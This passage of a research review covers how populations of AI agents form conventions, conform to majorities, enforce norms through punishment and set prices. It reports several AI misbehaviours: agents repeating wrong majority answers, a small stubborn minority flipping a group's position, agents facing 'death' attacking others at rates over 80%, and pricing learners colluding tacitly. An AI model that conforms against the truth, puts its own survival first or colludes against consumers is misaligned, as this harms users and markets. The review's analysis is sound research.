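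In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", by contrast, both agreements are stable, at −0.616 and −0.918. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the population moves towards it. The population always starts at the same point in the "African" basin, and a large population moves to the "African" agreement. In a population of three, a single unusual choice can change the memories of two thirds of the agents, which is often enough to move the population into the "White" basin.

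In populations between these extremes, some runs settle quickly after a lucky early streak, while others stay divided for a long time before moving towards the favoured word. As the population grows, runs that end on the less favoured word become rarer and take longer than the others, until they stop occurring.

The group size at which this happens varies widely, so there is no general number of agents above which a group counts as large. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" were already fully predictable with two agents, while QwQ populations choosing between "Black" and "White" still occasionally produced unexpected results with up to about 10,000. These thresholds are approximate, since even 1,000 identical results can't rule out an exception that occurs once in several thousand runs.

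A few large populations never reach a consensus. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", deviations from agreement on either word grow, so a large population keeps using both. Small Llama populations do agree on one word, apparently because chance leads them to a consensus that a large population would never reach.

Predictable outcomes also complicate one test for a norm. Anagnou and Salge look for repeated runs that settle on different behaviours. A population of 1,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" fails this test because it settles on "African" every time. Yet single agents are neutral between the two words and groups of three often choose "White", so individual preference does not explain the result. Researchers have to compare groups of different sizes to find the effect of interaction in such a case.

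### How far the results extend

Every population in this research consisted of copies of one model. Phi and GPT-4o agents have opposite tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", and these experiments don't show which tendency would prevail if the two models had to agree. The study of group size also gave agents only two words to choose from. The earlier ten-letter populations favoured some letters over others, so collective bias isn't limited to choices between two options, but the thresholds could be quite different with more options.

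Random pairing is a less serious limitation. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* placed the same simulated agents on fixed networks, where most could meet only a few others. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. "She" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents, and in all runs with larger populations, when any agent could meet any other. But when each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

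Fixed neighbours can produce agreement where random pairing prevents it. Large Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus under random pairing, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction. Agents that keep meeting the same partners develop related memories. The equation for large populations leaves this out because it assumes random pairing.

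The agents also only exchanged single words. Flint and colleagues found that collective biases still appeared, and strengthened with group size, when agents gave short reasons for their choices. They haven't established whether reversals also occur in that version.

The paper calls these effects "collective misalignment", which could easily mislead. In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a system departs from human values or intentions, but here it means only that a group's choice departs from its members' initial preferences. A population that settles on "African" over "White" hasn't expressed a view about people, since the words are labels for moves in a game. A reversal could even be welcome if the agents' initial preference was a prejudice that their developers wanted to remove.

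## How majorities hold a population together and minorities overturn it

In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time and earn points for matching. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) removed the points and showed each agent what all the others were choosing, to find out whether agents would still agree and how large a group could get before agreement failed. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

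### Following the majority without a reward

Each group starts evenly split between two meaningless options, the letters "k" and "z". At each update, the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, under random names, with the option each currently supports. The agent then states which option it wants to support. The prompt calls the others "your friends" but doesn't instruct the agent to agree with them. The agent has no memory and can't see its own earlier choice. Many models are slightly biased toward one letter, so the program swaps the labels at random between updates.

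The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, with about ten updates per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

This agreement isn't emergent in the strict sense, because the list lets agents see which option is ahead. But the experiment shows that agents will follow a majority when nothing rewards them for it.

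To measure how strongly they follow it, the researchers define the lead m as the number of agents on the first option minus the number on the second, divided by the size of the group. If 55 of 100 agents choose "k", its lead is 0.1. The chance that an updating agent picks the first option is then roughly:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent picks either side with equal probability, and at very high values it always joins the larger side. The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

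When 55% of agents support "k", a lead of 0.1, an updating agent subject to a majority force of 1.5 picks "k" 57.4% of the time, so on average the updates widen the lead. With a force of 0.8, the agent picks "k" only 54.0% of the time, and the lead slowly disappears. The threshold is a force of 1, because a small lead m changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m, where β is the majority force.

A force above 1 produces a majority, but a large group may never become unanimous. At 1.5, it settles with about 93% of agents on one option. Even when nearly everyone agrees, each updating agent has a chance of about e^(−2β) of picking the other option, so a group of N agents has around N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. The group can easily reach full agreement only if that number is below about one, which requires:

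β > ½ ln N

This works out at about 1.5 for 20 agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000.

### Why large groups split

For most of the ten models, the majority force fell as the group grew, while the force needed for full agreement rises with group size. De Marzo and colleagues call the size at which the two cross the critical group size. Below it, the time to reach agreement grows logarithmically with group size, but above it the time grows exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees.

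The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had well above the required force at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In one simulation, the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and divided them by opinion whenever a group failed to agree. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

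It isn't clear why the force falls. The researchers tested whether models lose count in a long list by asking for the most common letter in a sequence. With 501 letters and a fairly close split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Yet it couldn't follow a majority in a group of 20. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the prompt matters. That seems right, but the counting prompt also includes an instruction to find the most common letter, whereas the social prompt leaves open whether the majority is relevant. Perhaps these models are less likely to treat the majority as relevant when the list is longer.

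The decline may also be specific to older models. A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), measured three newer ones, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and found that the force stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. If that holds for larger groups, critical sizes could be enormous, because a group ten times as large needs a force only 1.15 higher. A constant force of 5 would be enough for about 22,000 agents.

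Among the original ten models, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers compare this size with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 relationships a person can supposedly keep up, and suggest that intelligence limits group size in both cases, but I would not put much weight on this.

 

People have to build and maintain relationships, while these agents receive a complete list of everyone's choices at every update. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* also points out that human groups coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, none of which played a part here.

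### When the majority is wrong

Neither letter was a wrong answer, so following the majority did no harm. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it. Twelve models that can read images had to say which of two colours, lines or boxes of dots matched a reference. The researchers kept only images that a model always judged correctly on its own, then added wrong answers attributed to other "participants" to the prompt.

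The more wrong answers a model saw, the more likely it was to repeat them, and some models eventually did so almost every time. In a few larger models the effect levelled off after three or four wrong answers, about the same point as in people, who then err 30% to 40% of the time. Harder images produced more conformity. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that the other participants would see their answer.

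Dissent greatly reduced conformity. In the colour task, Qwen2.5 32B conformed much less even when just a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and hardly at all when half were. This is reassuring for mixed groups, but less so for copies of one model, which may all make the same mistake without any dissent.

Models also followed "scientists" and "judges" more than "kids" or "chatbots", and members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the groups were distinguished only by arbitrary letters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) likewise reports that agreement within a model's own group made the model more likely to accept a wrong answer, while agreement among outsiders made it less likely to do so.

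Not every model conforms. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B followed a unanimous wrong majority in at most about 1% of trials. The larger gpt-oss-120B followed it only when the prompt named the experiment. That looks very much like a model reproducing a famous result, which is what Barrie and Törnberg suspected was happening in the naming game. Reproducing a known result can't easily explain why conformity in Bellina's models rose steadily with the difficulty of the image. But those models came from other families and had to reply with a single letter, so both results may hold for the models and prompts tested.

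### Groups stuck against their own leaning

Many choices have no correct answer, but models still have a preference. The follow-up by De Marzo and colleagues gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first position. If the majority force is strong and the bias weak, a group that starts with a large majority against its bias can stay there. The limit is:

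|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For a force of 2, this gives a bias of about 0.27. An agent with that bias picks its favoured position 74% of the time when the others are evenly split, yet a group of such agents can still remain stuck on the opposite position, though only barely.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% started on "biological sex classification", virtually every run ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the bias was strong enough to move the group to renewable energy from any starting split. Gemma groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

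Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes this as models adopting "unsafe values", which overstates it. Most of the pairs are contested political questions, and a few are harmless, such as cats and dogs. As in the study of group size, "misaligned" means only that a group settles on the position its members were biased against. The agents only named a position, with little or no reasoning beforehand, and never acted on it. The experiment does show that a majority can override a preference measured in neutral conditions. It doesn't show whether a majority would as easily override a refusal to do something harmful, which is probably a more important question for safety.

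### How many agents it takes to overturn an agreement

A group can also be pushed into such a state.

The same researchers added stubborn agents, which support one position whatever the others do, and later removed them. With 35 stubborn agents among 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group switched to "biological sex classification" and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. The remaining agents did not remember them, but each still saw a list full of the new position. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

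Thirty-five against 50 is a large minority, although the researchers report that fewer than 10% can be enough for some pairs. In their formula, the number needed depends on the majority force. In a group with no bias, overturning an agreement takes about 19 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones when the force is 2, and about 32 when it is 3. Strong conformity therefore protects a group from a takeover, but also makes a takeover harder to reverse. An attacker might need fewer agents if those agents posted more often, because agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them.

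Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test in the naming game. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name, then introduced a committed minority that always played the other name. The critical mass is the smallest such minority that flips the whole population.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established name ranged from 2% in Llama 3 populations to 67%, a majority, in Llama 2 populations. In a population of 48, 2% is one agent. The collective bias described earlier explains much of this range, because the name a population tends to favour is harder to replace than its rival. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents, much as large Llama populations would switch from "straight" to "gay".

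The two extremes aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions and the others five, and a shorter memory probably makes an agent easier to sway. For models other than Llama 3, the researchers counted only flips that happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

The best-known estimate of the critical mass in people is 25%, from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues that used a similar game. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%, and those from studies of real social change range from 0.3% to 40%. The 25% figure falls within the range for language models, but it would be a poor guide to any particular population of agents. A developer would have to measure the critical mass for the model in use, and do so separately for each convention they might need to defend.

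### Who meets whom

In both kinds of experiment, every agent could meet or see every other. Real systems often control which agents communicate, and *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) tests what happens when this depends on how similar the agents already are. Ten agents played a naming game with ten nonsense labels for 200 rounds. The researchers could read the probability each model gave to every label, so the program could pair agents by their label preferences.

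In populations that mixed four small models, and with agents that remembered past partners, the pairing rule made a large difference:

| How the program paired agents | Runs that ended in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Only with agents of similar preferences | 21 of 126 |
| The same agents in each round, but with random partners | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, drawn at random from all agents | 78 of 126 |
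| Across groups with different preferences first | 14 of 18 |

Pairing agents by similarity turns early differences into lasting cliques. Two agents that drift apart stop meeting, so neither sees evidence that could bring it back toward the other. The rule also left some agents without a partner for long stretches, but this explains only part of the gap between the first and third rows. When the program gave every agent a partner in every round and still matched the most similar agents, none of 27 runs ended in agreement.

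Contact helped only if agents could remember it. Without a record of their partners' labels, no population agreed under any pairing rule.

Some mixtures of models stayed divided even when their agents interacted often. In one population of Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama agents, eight kept using one label and two the other, and the split followed model family. When an agent from another family used a different label, Yi agents adopted it at most 3% of the time, and the other models adopted Yi's labels almost as rarely. Yet populations made up entirely of Yi agents usually agreed on a label. A model that rarely adopts other models' labels behaves much like a committed minority, although nobody instructed it to keep its own.

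Agreement can also be short-lived. Across 72 matched settings, populations of Qwen2.5-14B always reached agreement and then lost it, while populations of Qwen2.5-32B lost it in only three. The smaller model gives great weight to its latest interaction, so one stray choice could unsettle a group that had already agreed. When two remembered partners had used one label and the most recent had used another, the smaller model chose the most recent label 92% of the time, compared with 25% for the larger model.

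Saab and Abdallah also replaced the nonsense labels with answers to exam questions, using six copies of Qwen2.5-7B. On 100 MMLU questions chosen because the model was unsure of them, random pairing led to unanimous correct answers in 14% of runs and unanimous wrong answers in 28%. Pairing by similarity reduced these to 8% and 18%. Individual answers were right about a third of the time under either rule, so the extra contact under random pairing made the agents agree more often without making them more accurate.

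## How punishment turns a habit into an enforced norm

An agent in a naming game scores more by using the common name, and no agent can choose to punish another for using a different one. Many useful rules are harder to sustain. A rule against cheating requires agents to give up a gain, so it probably needs enforcement, and the enforcer has to give something up too. When one agent punishes a cheat, the deterrence benefits the whole group, including the agents that did nothing to enforce the rule. Each agent would do better to leave the punishing to others, but if they all do that, nobody enforces the rule. Game theorists call this second-order free riding.

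### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled the problem in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty simulated agents take turns deciding whether to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Each time, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any particular agent would see the cheating. An agent that sees it can give up 2 points to make the cheat lose 9.

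Each agent's strategy is two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is boldness, and the agent cheats whenever its boldness is higher than S. The second is vengefulness, the probability that the agent punishes an offence it sees. After every four rounds, the program makes two copies of each agent that scored well above average, one copy of each middling agent and none of the worst. It also occasionally changes the copies at random.

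If the other agents have an average vengefulness of V, a cheat can expect to lose 9 × 19 × S × V, or 171SV, points. With S at 0.5 and V at only 1/7, that is about 12 points, four times what the cheat gains. Even mild vengefulness therefore makes boldness a bad strategy. But vengeful agents lose points each time they punish, so they leave fewer copies than agents that don't punish. Vengefulness declines until agents can gain by cheating again, and the norm collapses. Axelrod's five runs ended in three different ways, but Galan and Izquierdo's analysis supports his view that a population would spend most of its time in the collapsed state.

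Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. If an agent sees an offence and doesn't punish it, each of the other 18 agents may notice, again with probability S, and may give up 2 points to make the shirker lose 9. An agent that lets a cheat go now loses 162SV points on average. In the same example, it loses nearly 12 points and saves only 2 by not punishing.

Punishing shirkers, the agents that fail to punish cheats, seems to recreate the original problem, since some agent must give up points to do it. Axelrod's model avoids this only because it uses the same level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment. An agent that punished cheats but ignored shirkers would save points at no risk to itself, but the model cannot represent such an agent.

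Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo, with far more computing power, found that this is true only in the short run. Random changes can eventually take a population from any state to any other, so the starting conditions stop mattering. With Axelrod's parameters, metanorms fail to prevent cheating most of the time in the long run. Slightly different parameters, or different choices about arbitrary details, could also reverse the results. The model shows how a metanorm could make enforcement worthwhile, but it's weak evidence that one would last.

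### Practice on a pointless rule

Axelrod's agents can punish with a single ready-made action, but a reinforcement learner has to learn by trial and error how to spot an offender, get within range and aim. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents acquire these skills in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They rewarded agents for enforcement, which avoided the problem of who would bear the burden of it.

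Each population had 12 learning agents that started with random weights, and eight of them at a time moved around a small grid eating berries. A berry was worth 4 points. One type was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target.

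The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry changed an agent's colour, which the other agents could see but the offender could not. Any agent that hit a marked offender with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries and could not easily tell which one was responsible. The taboo gave agents a prompt penalty to learn from instead of this delayed harm, and they soon spent much less time poisoned. Once they had learned the rule, the group also earned more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

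Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further, but only for part of training. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with it and 15 without it, and divided training into ten equal periods. Populations with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth isn't significant after correcting for ten comparisons. There was no significant difference in the other periods.

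Catching an offender takes the same skills whatever the offence, but an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. Two taboos produce more offences early on than one, which gives agents more practice at catching offenders. Agents then punish offences more reliably, so they learn sooner to avoid both berries, including the one that actually harms them.

To check this, the researchers took agents out of training and put each one alone in a room with one object. Agents from groups with two taboos were quicker to attack a marked agent and slower to approach the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with two taboos, at −0.39, and could be due to chance.

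This is a convincing account of how agents learn to enforce a rule, but the researchers built in most of the norm. They chose the taboos, the program marked the offenders, and an agent gained the equivalent of almost four berries by punishing one. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that punishment would evolve without that reward. They suspect that agents would also learn to punish shirkers if the program marked them, but they didn't test this. Every population had to enforce the taboos it was given, so different runs couldn't settle on different rules.

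### Learning what the group disapproves of

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed rule with a general motive to punish whatever the group punishes, and let the group work out what that would be.

In their main game, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any bush in another colour. The more of the field a colour covers, the faster its berries grow, so the group does best by planting just one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half have the same preference for green. The two halves therefore disagree about which colour to plant, and each agent would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey again after eating, so agents that don't plant are easy to spot.

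Agents can zap each other. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points and removes it from the game for a while. Each agent trains its own classifier on a public record of who could have zapped whom, what the potential zapper saw, and whether it zapped. The classifier is a network that predicts from such a view whether a group member would zap.

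The classifier's prediction then affects the agent's reward:

- If the agent zaps when its classifier predicts a zap, it gains 0.2 points.
- If it zaps when the classifier predicts none, it loses 0.4 points.
- If it doesn't zap, nothing is added or taken away.

The bonus is a fifth of the value of an ordinary berry, which makes it a much weaker incentive than the one in Köster's experiment, but it was enough to magnify small chance patterns. If agents happened to zap grey agents slightly more often than others, the classifiers learned this pattern and zapping grey agents became more rewarding, so more agents did it. Over 20 runs, the leading colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and groups earned more than groups of ordinary learners with the same beam. The total number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from a change in which agents were zapped.

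Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If the agents in a group planted a lot of blue early on and zapped those that didn't, their classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved. This fits a theoretical result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, cited by Anagnou and Salge, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other effects, so groups end up enforcing different customs by historical accident. Vinitsky's colours are a much better candidate for a norm than Köster's taboos, because the rule varied between runs and the agents' own sanctions helped maintain it.

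The researchers also tested the design on a second game, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell, so in the main experiments the researchers stopped the classifiers' learning partway through. They aren't sure why this was necessary. It may be that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifiers see no more examples of punishment and forget what to punish.

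Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to punish in line with the group, the public record, the visible signs of each agent's conduct and the point at which the classifiers stopped learning. The choice of colour and the pattern of punishment that supported it emerged. But a built-in bonus for punishing doesn't solve the second-order problem, because it doesn't explain why anyone would agree to provide the bonus. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, can learn to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war even though nobody rewards them for punishing as such.

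Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue that training a single model on human approval is a kind of social maintenance, but that it ends before the model starts working with other agents. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents' sanctions change one another's rewards during training. So if a researcher disabled the beam after training and the agents kept planting blue, the habit would still count as their own norm.

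### Generosity that passes between generations

Language-model agents can write and revise their strategies in plain English, so researchers can watch for a norm to emerge without building a special motive into each agent. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with the donor game, a standard experiment.

Twelve agents, all running the same model, each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets double that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. Agents end with 10 units each if everyone gives nothing, and an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

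The six agents with the most resources survive into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and then each writes its own strategy. This continues for ten generations.

A donor can punish a stingy recipient by giving it little. The donor loses nothing in the current round, but its reputation may suffer, because its next partner could mistake it for another miser. Each donor therefore saw how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. In principle, this lets a donor recognise that a low donation was a justified response to a miser.

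The researchers tested three models from 2024, with five runs each. They then repeated the experiment with costly punishment, in which a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Average change in donations per generation, in its best run | Encounters with costly punishment | Effect of the punishment option on final resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
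| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

On average, cooperation rose in the Claude populations and declined in the GPT-4o ones, while several Gemini runs improved and then crashed. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20% of its resources, while one in the tenth generation planned to give 6%. Claude strategies became elaborate formulas with weighted averages, minimum donations and smaller donations to ungenerous agents. One included a bonus for the closing rounds, although agents didn't know how many rounds there would be.

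Even with Claude, only three of the five runs developed cooperation. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs enough initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity made no difference, the three most generous groups would be the three successes one time in ten by chance.

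It is also unclear what drove the increase. Generous agents might survive more often because others reward them, which is how a norm of reciprocity would spread. In the best Claude run, selection favoured generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. If a model makes a strategy a little kinder each time it rewrites one, donations will rise even if nobody punishes misers. Running the same process with survivors chosen at random would test this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a condition without selection for this reason, but in a different game.

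A version in which donors saw only the recipient's last donation provides better evidence that reputation mattered. Cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's gains disappeared. Without the longer chain, a donor can't tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. But agents can also learn from the longer chain how generous the population is in general, and that might have been what helped.

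The effect of costly punishment is harder to interpret than the averages suggest. Each generation played the game twice, which gives about 7,200 encounters over five runs. Claude agents' punishment rate of 0.06% therefore amounts to roughly four punishments in total, too few to have directly made their populations much richer. The agents may still have given more to avoid punishment, since the prompt reminded them that others might punish them, and a threat can work even if it is rarely carried out. But results varied a lot between Claude runs, and with only five of them the increase could partly be luck. Gemini agents, by contrast, punished in one encounter out of seven and destroyed much of what they had.

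Each of these populations consisted of copies of a single model, and developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Greater ability doesn't guarantee more cooperation. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2025 experiment by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 contributed far less to a common pool than some conventional models.

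### When agents punish the punisher

In the donor game, an agent could in principle punish another for failing to punish, by giving little to an agent that had been generous to a miser. A group that regularly did this would have a metanorm like Axelrod's. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) looks for such metanorms in an adaptation of Axelrod's game played by seven GPT-4 agents.

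Each agent first takes a test worth about 50 points and can cheat to gain about 30 more. The program then announces the scores in a way that reveals who cheated, and the agents take turns discussing the scores. A speaker can name the next speaker or give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. These numbers are Axelrod's multiplied by ten, but the listed payoffs leave out the harm that cheating does to everyone else. The prompt also gives each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness, such as "5 out of 7".

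Agents punished most when the prompt made them both very bold and very vengeful. In two of the ten discussions among such agents, nearly everyone had cheated, and the agents that punished cheaters were punished in return. The others judged that punishing anyone when everyone had cheated disrupted order. In two more discussions, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheater. Two discussions had no punishment.

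Under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punish others for letting cheats go. The agents in this study punished others for punishing cheats, so it seems wrong for Horiguchi and colleagues to call this a metanorm, and for Anagnou and Salge to list the study as an example of Axelrod's metanorms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of people, uses a broader definition of metanorms, as informal rules about how to enforce norms. "Don't punish what everyone does" would qualify, but it protects cheating, which is the opposite of what Axelrod's metanorm does. Two discussions out of ten are also very little evidence for any rule, particularly when the prompt had told every agent to be vengeful.

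The researchers also let strategies evolve over 40 generations. They replaced the two numerical traits with short written personalities. Higher-scoring agents passed theirs on, and the model rephrased them from one generation to the next. Cheats quickly disappeared in two of five trials, but in another a large share of the agents kept cheating. More cheating generally came with more punishment, so punishment alone evidently didn't guarantee an honest group. The starting mix of personalities seems to have mattered a great deal, as initial generosity may have in the donor game.

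### What is at stake for the agents

A penalty can enforce a norm only if it threatens something that affects how the agent behaves. Anagnou and Salge call this a stake, and they don't assume that the agent feels anything about it. Their main objection to the experiments on language models is that the researchers wrote the stakes into the prompt. In the donor game, for example, the researchers told agents to finish with as many units as possible. Such experiments show that language models can sustain norms when they have a stake, but not which stakes they would have in a situation without a score.

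Laboratory experiments on people usually specify payoffs too, but Anagnou and Salge answer that we already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about the equivalent for language models. The same question doesn't arise for reinforcement learners that start from random weights, because the designed reward is the only stake they have.

The objection is strongest against Horiguchi's study, where even the agents' vengefulness came from the prompt. Anagnou and Salge's further claim, that the results follow largely from the payoffs, is less convincing. The three models in the donor game had the same payoffs and instructions, yet donations rose in one model's populations and fell in another's. The difference must have come from something the models acquired in training.

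The Claude agents' greater generosity needn't reflect a stake in fairness or in the group's welfare. They may have been generous by habit, or better at working out that mutual generosity produces the most units. The donor game can't separate these explanations, because the instruction to maximise units applies throughout. So the objection holds in a narrower form. The experiment shows differences that come from training, but not what the agents would protect, or give up units to enforce, if nobody had told them what to maximise.

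Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. The models sided with their peers more often when the ballot was named instead of secret, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when the peers were colleagues they would keep working with. Five of the six models showed this kind of conformity. They behaved as if the reactions of others mattered, although the prompt gave no score for approval. A group could use that tendency to enforce a rule.

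Penalties might also work by threatening an agent's survival. In a 2025 simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, agents were told only that they would die and be removed if their energy ran out. Many then abandoned a task that meant crossing a lethal zone, and under extreme scarcity some of the strongest models attacked others at rates over 80%. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence and suggest that the models learned from human writing to treat death as something to avoid, which is different from a biological instinct. The origin of this behavior may not matter much for enforcement, as long as the threat changes what the agent does.

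None of this shows a group of agents using such a stake to maintain a norm. In an ordinary conformity test, the "peers" are lines of text that can't react to the model. Anagnou and Salge propose letting the same models interact and reward or penalise each other, and comparing vague instructions with explicit payoffs. In the donor game, for instance, one set of agents could keep the instruction to maximise units while another was asked only to manage its resources sensibly. If agents in the second set still gave up units to punish misers, the instruction to maximise couldn't be the reason. Researchers could then compare a model before and after instruction tuning to find out which stage of training the behaviour came from. They could also look for enforcement without an experimenter's payoffs on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though conditions there are less controlled.

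Either kind of study would have to vary the penalty as well as record it. If a harsher penalty doesn't change an agent's conduct, the agent isn't acting on what it stands to lose, and the group can complain about violations but can't enforce the rule.

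## How pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement

Two petrol stations on the same road can both charge more than competition would normally allow, without discussing it, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. It works like an enforced norm in which the high price is the rule and a period of low prices is the penalty for breaking it. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover sellers that never made one.

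### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

The experiment that started most of the current debate is from 2020. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time. With 100 potential customers, seller 1 sells:

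100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and each earns 22.29 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each.

If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 32.3. If one cuts its price to 1.60, it earns 35.5 in that period and its rival's profit drops to 22.5. The rival can then raise its profit to about 27.8 by cutting its own price to 1.53. Retaliating can therefore earn a seller more than holding its price, whereas a player who punishes a cheat in Axelrod's norms game always loses points. This makes it easier for punishment to arise here without a special bonus, but also harder to recognise, since a seller that answers a price cut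 may only be trying to raise its current profit.

The sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous period. There are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the seller updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

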